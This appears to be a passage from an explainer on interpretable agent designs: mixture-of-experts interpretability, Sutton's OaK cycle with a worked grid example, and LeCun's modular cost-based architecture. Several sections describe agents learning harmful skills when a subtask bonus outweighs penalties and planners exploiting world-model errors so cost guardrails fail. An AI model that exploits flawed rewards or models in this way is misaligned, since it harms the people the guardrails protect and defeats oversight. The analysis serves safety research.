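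Experts in ordinary models still develop some meaning. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) described in words every expert in selected layers of three such models, and most of the descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. The scores were highest for the model that uses the smallest share of its experts at a time, about 6%. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains the routing by finding the internal features that best predict when the router will choose an expert, collecting texts where both a feature and the expert are active, and having a language model describe what the texts have in common.

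Other researchers have tried to build experts that are easier to interpret from the start. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, group these designs by what they change:

- **The inside of each expert:** MoE-X keeps most of an expert's internal signals at zero, so that each remaining signal is more likely to have a single meaning.
- **The number of experts:** MONET and MxD build hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, each meant to handle one narrow feature. With so many, it is harder to keep them all in use.
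- **The router:** Task-Based MoE includes information about the task in the routing decision, and Apollo-MoE groups its experts by language family.

A person would learn much less from even perfectly labelled experts than from AgentFlow's log. Each token passes through several experts in one layer after another, and the experts exchange lists of numbers instead of sentences. The labels might show that an expert handles dates or French verbs, but not that the model is looking for an ID number. Gao and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tried interpretable designs on small or medium-sized models, and judge them by measures such as sparsity, which don't reliably indicate whether a person can understand the model.

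## OaK and LeCun's architecture: proposals for a complete modular agent

AgentFlow's modules all began as copies of a language model, which had learned mostly from human writing. Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, who both doubt that language models are enough for general intelligence, have each proposed a complete agent that would learn mainly by acting in the world or observing it. LeCun published his design in 2022, and Sutton presented his, called OaK (short for Options and Knowledge), in 2025. Both designs include a learned world model and planning on several timescales. Researchers have so far built only parts of each. In LeCun's design, engineers decide what each module is for, whereas an OaK agent would invent most of its own skills and concepts.

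### One doorway through the OaK cycle

An OaK agent describes its situation with features, which are numbers that each measure one aspect of it, such as whether a door is open. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of Sutton's talk on the website of the Alberta institute Amii, describes a cycle of five steps:

1. Construct a new feature.
2. Set a subtask based on the feature.
3. Learn an option that solves the subtask.
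4. Learn a model of what the option leads to.
5. Plan with that model.

In *The FOAK Cycle for Model-based Life-long Learning*, Sutton described an earlier version of OaK in which planning leads to more abstract features, which start the cycle again. For example, a feature for an open door might help the agent form a feature for a way out of the building.

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) tested the last four steps in a small grid with two rooms joined by a single doorway. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in the second room. The shortest route to the doorway crosses squares that each give a reward of −1, while a longer route avoids them. The discount factor is 0.99.

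The feature in this example is 1 when the agent is in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. For the subtask, the agent still collects its ordinary rewards, and it also gets credit for the state in which it stops:

stopping value = estimated value of the state + (b − w) × feature

Here w is what the feature currently adds to the estimated value of a state, and b is a more optimistic figure. The agent's estimates all start at 0 and the researchers set b to 1, so stopping in the doorway is worth 1.

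The agent then moves at random and learns from this experience how to solve the subtask. The resulting option takes the longer route, which reaches the doorway in 12 moves without penalty. The option's model predicts a reward of 0 along the way and an arrival in the doorway, discounted by 0.99¹², or 0.886.

Suppose the planner has already calculated the doorway's value as 0.951, because the goal is six moves further on. It can then calculate the starting square's value in one update, as 0.886 × 0.951 = 0.843. If it could simulate only single moves, it would need at least 12 updates to carry the doorway's value back to the starting square.

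In the experiment, planning was much faster with this option than with single moves alone. A second option, which took the shortest route straight across the costly squares, made planning slower than having no option. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the second option was rarely part of a good route, but the planner still had to consider it at every square.

The size of b also affects what the agent learns. When the researchers raised it to 100, the bonus for reaching the doorway outweighed the penalties, and the agent learned to cross the penalized squares. If those squares stood for something a person wanted the agent to avoid, the agent would have learned a harmful skill from the subtask. The planner could still reject that skill, because the option's model includes the lost reward, but only if the model is accurate.

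A second test used four rooms, and a third of the agent's moves went in the wrong direction. Options learned this way again gave the fastest progress, ahead of shortest-path options and two established methods for discovering options. Planning with single moves eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value, though the difference may not be significant.

### Which steps work

These experiments leave out the first step of the cycle. The researchers gave every square its own feature and chose the doorways themselves. They also ran the other steps one after another, whereas an OaK agent would run all of them at once for as long as it operates.

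| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Construct a feature | Various ideas | A reliable way to build useful new features from old ones |
| Set a subtask | A formula that works on small grids | A tested way to choose which features deserve a subtask |
| Learn an option and its model | Standard algorithms that work on small grids | Large networks that can keep learning without losing what they know |
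| Plan | A method that works on small grids | A good way to choose which states to plan from |

Sutton's own account is similar. According to a summary by the blogger galtay, Sutton rated the progress on each part of OaK in his slides for the 2025 talk, with ratings ranging from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he said that the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason there were no large-scale examples of OaK to show (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026).

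Neural networks that keep learning tend to overwrite old skills, as CURIOUS did with picking and placing, or gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. This would be especially damaging in OaK, because later features build on earlier ones. If the doorway feature changed meaning, any option or model that relied on it could fail.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton proposes two remedies. The first is to give each weight in the network its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. Most weights would then hardly change when the agent learned something new. The second is to keep adding units with random weights and let training determine which are useful. Sutton and colleagues had already published an algorithm that does this, continual backprop. Javed, a former student of Sutton's, adds that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to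 an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

MuZero learns a model and plans with it, so Sutton's claim in the interview that nobody in the field has done this is too strong. Javed narrows the claim to models based on abstractions that the agent discovered itself. Even this is debatable, because HWM plans with long steps that it learned to summarise from recorded movements. But HWM doesn't turn what it learns into new features and subtasks, which is the part of OaK that nobody has shown working at scale.

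### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab, a company to pursue these ideas, on July 13, 2026. Both had left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), an article in the Canadian publication BetaKit, describes the company as in its earliest stages. According to Oak Lab's website, its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, which would be a major change from agents such as DQN and Rainbow.

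The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed says this is impossible with current technology, because keeping that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. Javed expects it to become possible in five to ten years, with results getting worse before they get better because the approach is so different. Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. The founders describe their methods and goals in the interview but report no experimental results from the company.

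### LeCun's six modules

Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, summarise the 2022 design. It has six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
- **The cost module** scores those states, and lower scores are better.
- **The actor** proposes sequences of actions and looks for one with a low cost.
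- **Short-term memory** stores states together with their costs.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

When the agent makes a decision, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores those results. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would change the predicted cost. It can therefore improve a plan step by step before acting.

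LeCun expects the world model to learn mainly by predicting hidden parts of its input, such as the next part of a video. Dawid and LeCun argue that this supplies millions of bits of information per example, whereas reward supplies a few bits for some examples. A model trained to make a single prediction of an image tends to average all the possibilities, which produces a blur. To avoid this, LeCun proposes predicting only the features that matter for a decision.

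### Fixed and learned costs

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, which covers basic needs comparable to pain and hunger, and training cannot change it. The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The two parts correspond to the reward and the value function in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the signs reversed. But the intrinsic cost function is built into the agent, so the agent can score an imagined state without visiting it.

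A simple way to combine the two parts is

total cost = intrinsic costs of the predicted states + critic's estimate for the last state

Suppose a delivery robot gets a penalty of 3 for each late parcel and 1 for each minute it spends with an empty battery, and it can simulate only the next five minutes. If it delivers one more parcel, it will get no penalty in those five minutes, but the critic predicts that it will later spend 20 minutes with an empty battery, so the total is 0 + 20 = 20. If it goes to charge instead, the parcel will be late but the battery won't run out. That total is 3 + 0 = 3, so the robot goes to charge.

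If the critic had instead predicted only two minutes with an empty battery, delivering the parcel would have a total cost of 0 + 2 = 2, and the robot would deliver it. The intrinsic costs are the same in both cases, so a person who read only those could not tell which action the robot would take. The critic matters more when the robot can simulate only a short way ahead.

Dawid and LeCun also write that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. An agent's social rules would then be mostly in the trainable part of the cost module, where they are harder to read and could change with further training.

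### What researchers have built

HWM and the H-JEPA agent, both from 2026, are the closest working examples of LeCun's design covered so far. H-JEPA is named after the hierarchical predictor that LeCun proposed as the design's main building block. Both systems' results support the idea of planning with learned models on several levels. But a person supplies HWM's goal as a picture, so its success doesn't show whether built-in needs, a critic and a configurator would work together.

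LeCun has since raised more than a billion dollars for a research lab that uses methods other than language models, as The Tech notes.

### Would explicit costs make an agent controllable?

An agent with LeCun's architecture chooses actions by looking for a plan with a low cost, so LeCun argues that engineers could influence everything it does by changing the costs. They could also add fixed costs as guardrails, such as a large one for hitting a person, and further training would not remove them. An undivided agent has no equivalent place to put such a rule.

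This is an advantage, but it depends on the accuracy of the other modules. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 per second of travel and 100 for hitting someone. The direct route takes six seconds, with a 10% chance of a collision, and a detour takes ten seconds with no risk. The expected penalty is 6 + 10 = 16 for the direct route and 10 for the detour, so the robot should take the detour. If the world model wrongly predicts a 1% chance of a collision, the expected penalty for the direct route is calculated as 6 + 1 = 7, and the robot takes it.

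Anyone could read the collision rule in this example, and the robot does use it. The mistake is in the world model, which may be as hard to interpret as MuZero's. Searching for the best-scoring plan can make such mistakes more likely to matter, because the search may pick a plan that scores well only because of a prediction error. Schiewer and colleagues saw something similar when their agent's policies exploited errors in its higher-level model.

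Some costs would be safer than others. A robot can measure its battery directly, so a cost for an empty battery needs little interpretation. A cost for hitting a person depends on the perception module recognising people, and if the module misclassifies a person as a coat stand, the guardrail has no effect. Engineers could use probes to check whether the predicted states include the person, as Bush and colleagues did for plans in Sokoban. An undivided agent requires the same kind of research, but here the engineers would have a much clearer idea of what to look for.

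### Who defines the parts

| | OaK | LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the parts stand for | Designers choose the types of part, and the agent creates the individual features, options and models | Designers define all six modules |
| What the agent learns | Features, subtasks, options, models, values and learning rates | At least the world model and the critic |
| Where a person can set goals | The reward | The intrinsic cost and, through the configurator, the current task |
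| Where a person can look | Each feature and the option and model based on it | The predicted states and their costs |

Sutton deliberately leaves the features to the agent. In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI systems with built-in human knowledge do well at first but eventually lose to systems that rely on learning and search and improve with more computation. OaK is therefore supposed to contain nothing specific to any one world. If Sutton is right, agents with subgoals that people named in advance, such as h-DQN and SDRL, will fall behind agents that invent their own. Mujoban is a partial counterexample because the modular robot gained a lot from its designers' knowledge of the puzzle, but Mujoban was a single task whose structure they understood well.

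A person could still set an OaK agent's overall goal through its reward. Forbidding a particular subgoal would be harder, because the person would first have to find out which feature it came from and what that feature meant.

### Would OaK's concepts have names?

OaK's structure would make its parts easier to name. Each subtask, option and model comes from one feature, so someone who worked out that feature 212 meant "open door" would also have a good first guess about option 212 and its predictions. In Director, a goal is a whole state, so a person has to work out which parts of it matter.

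The guess could still be wrong. In the two-room grid, the option based on the doorway heads for the doorway from most squares, but from squares close to the goal it heads for the goal, because the reward there is worth more than going back for the bonus. "Go to the doorway" is therefore an incomplete description of the option, even though the grid has only 72 squares and the researchers picked the feature themselves.

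Some invented concepts would probably match human ones. An agent that kept the features most useful for planning would have good reason to keep one for doorways, since they are useful to anyone who has to move between rooms. Other concepts might match nothing in ordinary language. Javed compares them to the ideas of elite athletes, who often have odd terms for very specific movements, and sometimes no term at all if they train alone. The concepts of a drone that navigates by echolocation, another of Javed's examples, would be even harder to name, because its most useful features might describe patterns of echoes that people have never had to tell apart.

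A concept without a name can still have a description. One subgoal that Bagaria and colleagues' agent found was to pick up a key with exactly one life left, which is easy to understand once somebody has worked it out. But an OaK agent would build features out of other features, so a description might depend on several more that nobody has interpreted yet. The agent would also keep learning after the description was written, so someone would have to check periodically that feature 212 still represented an open door.
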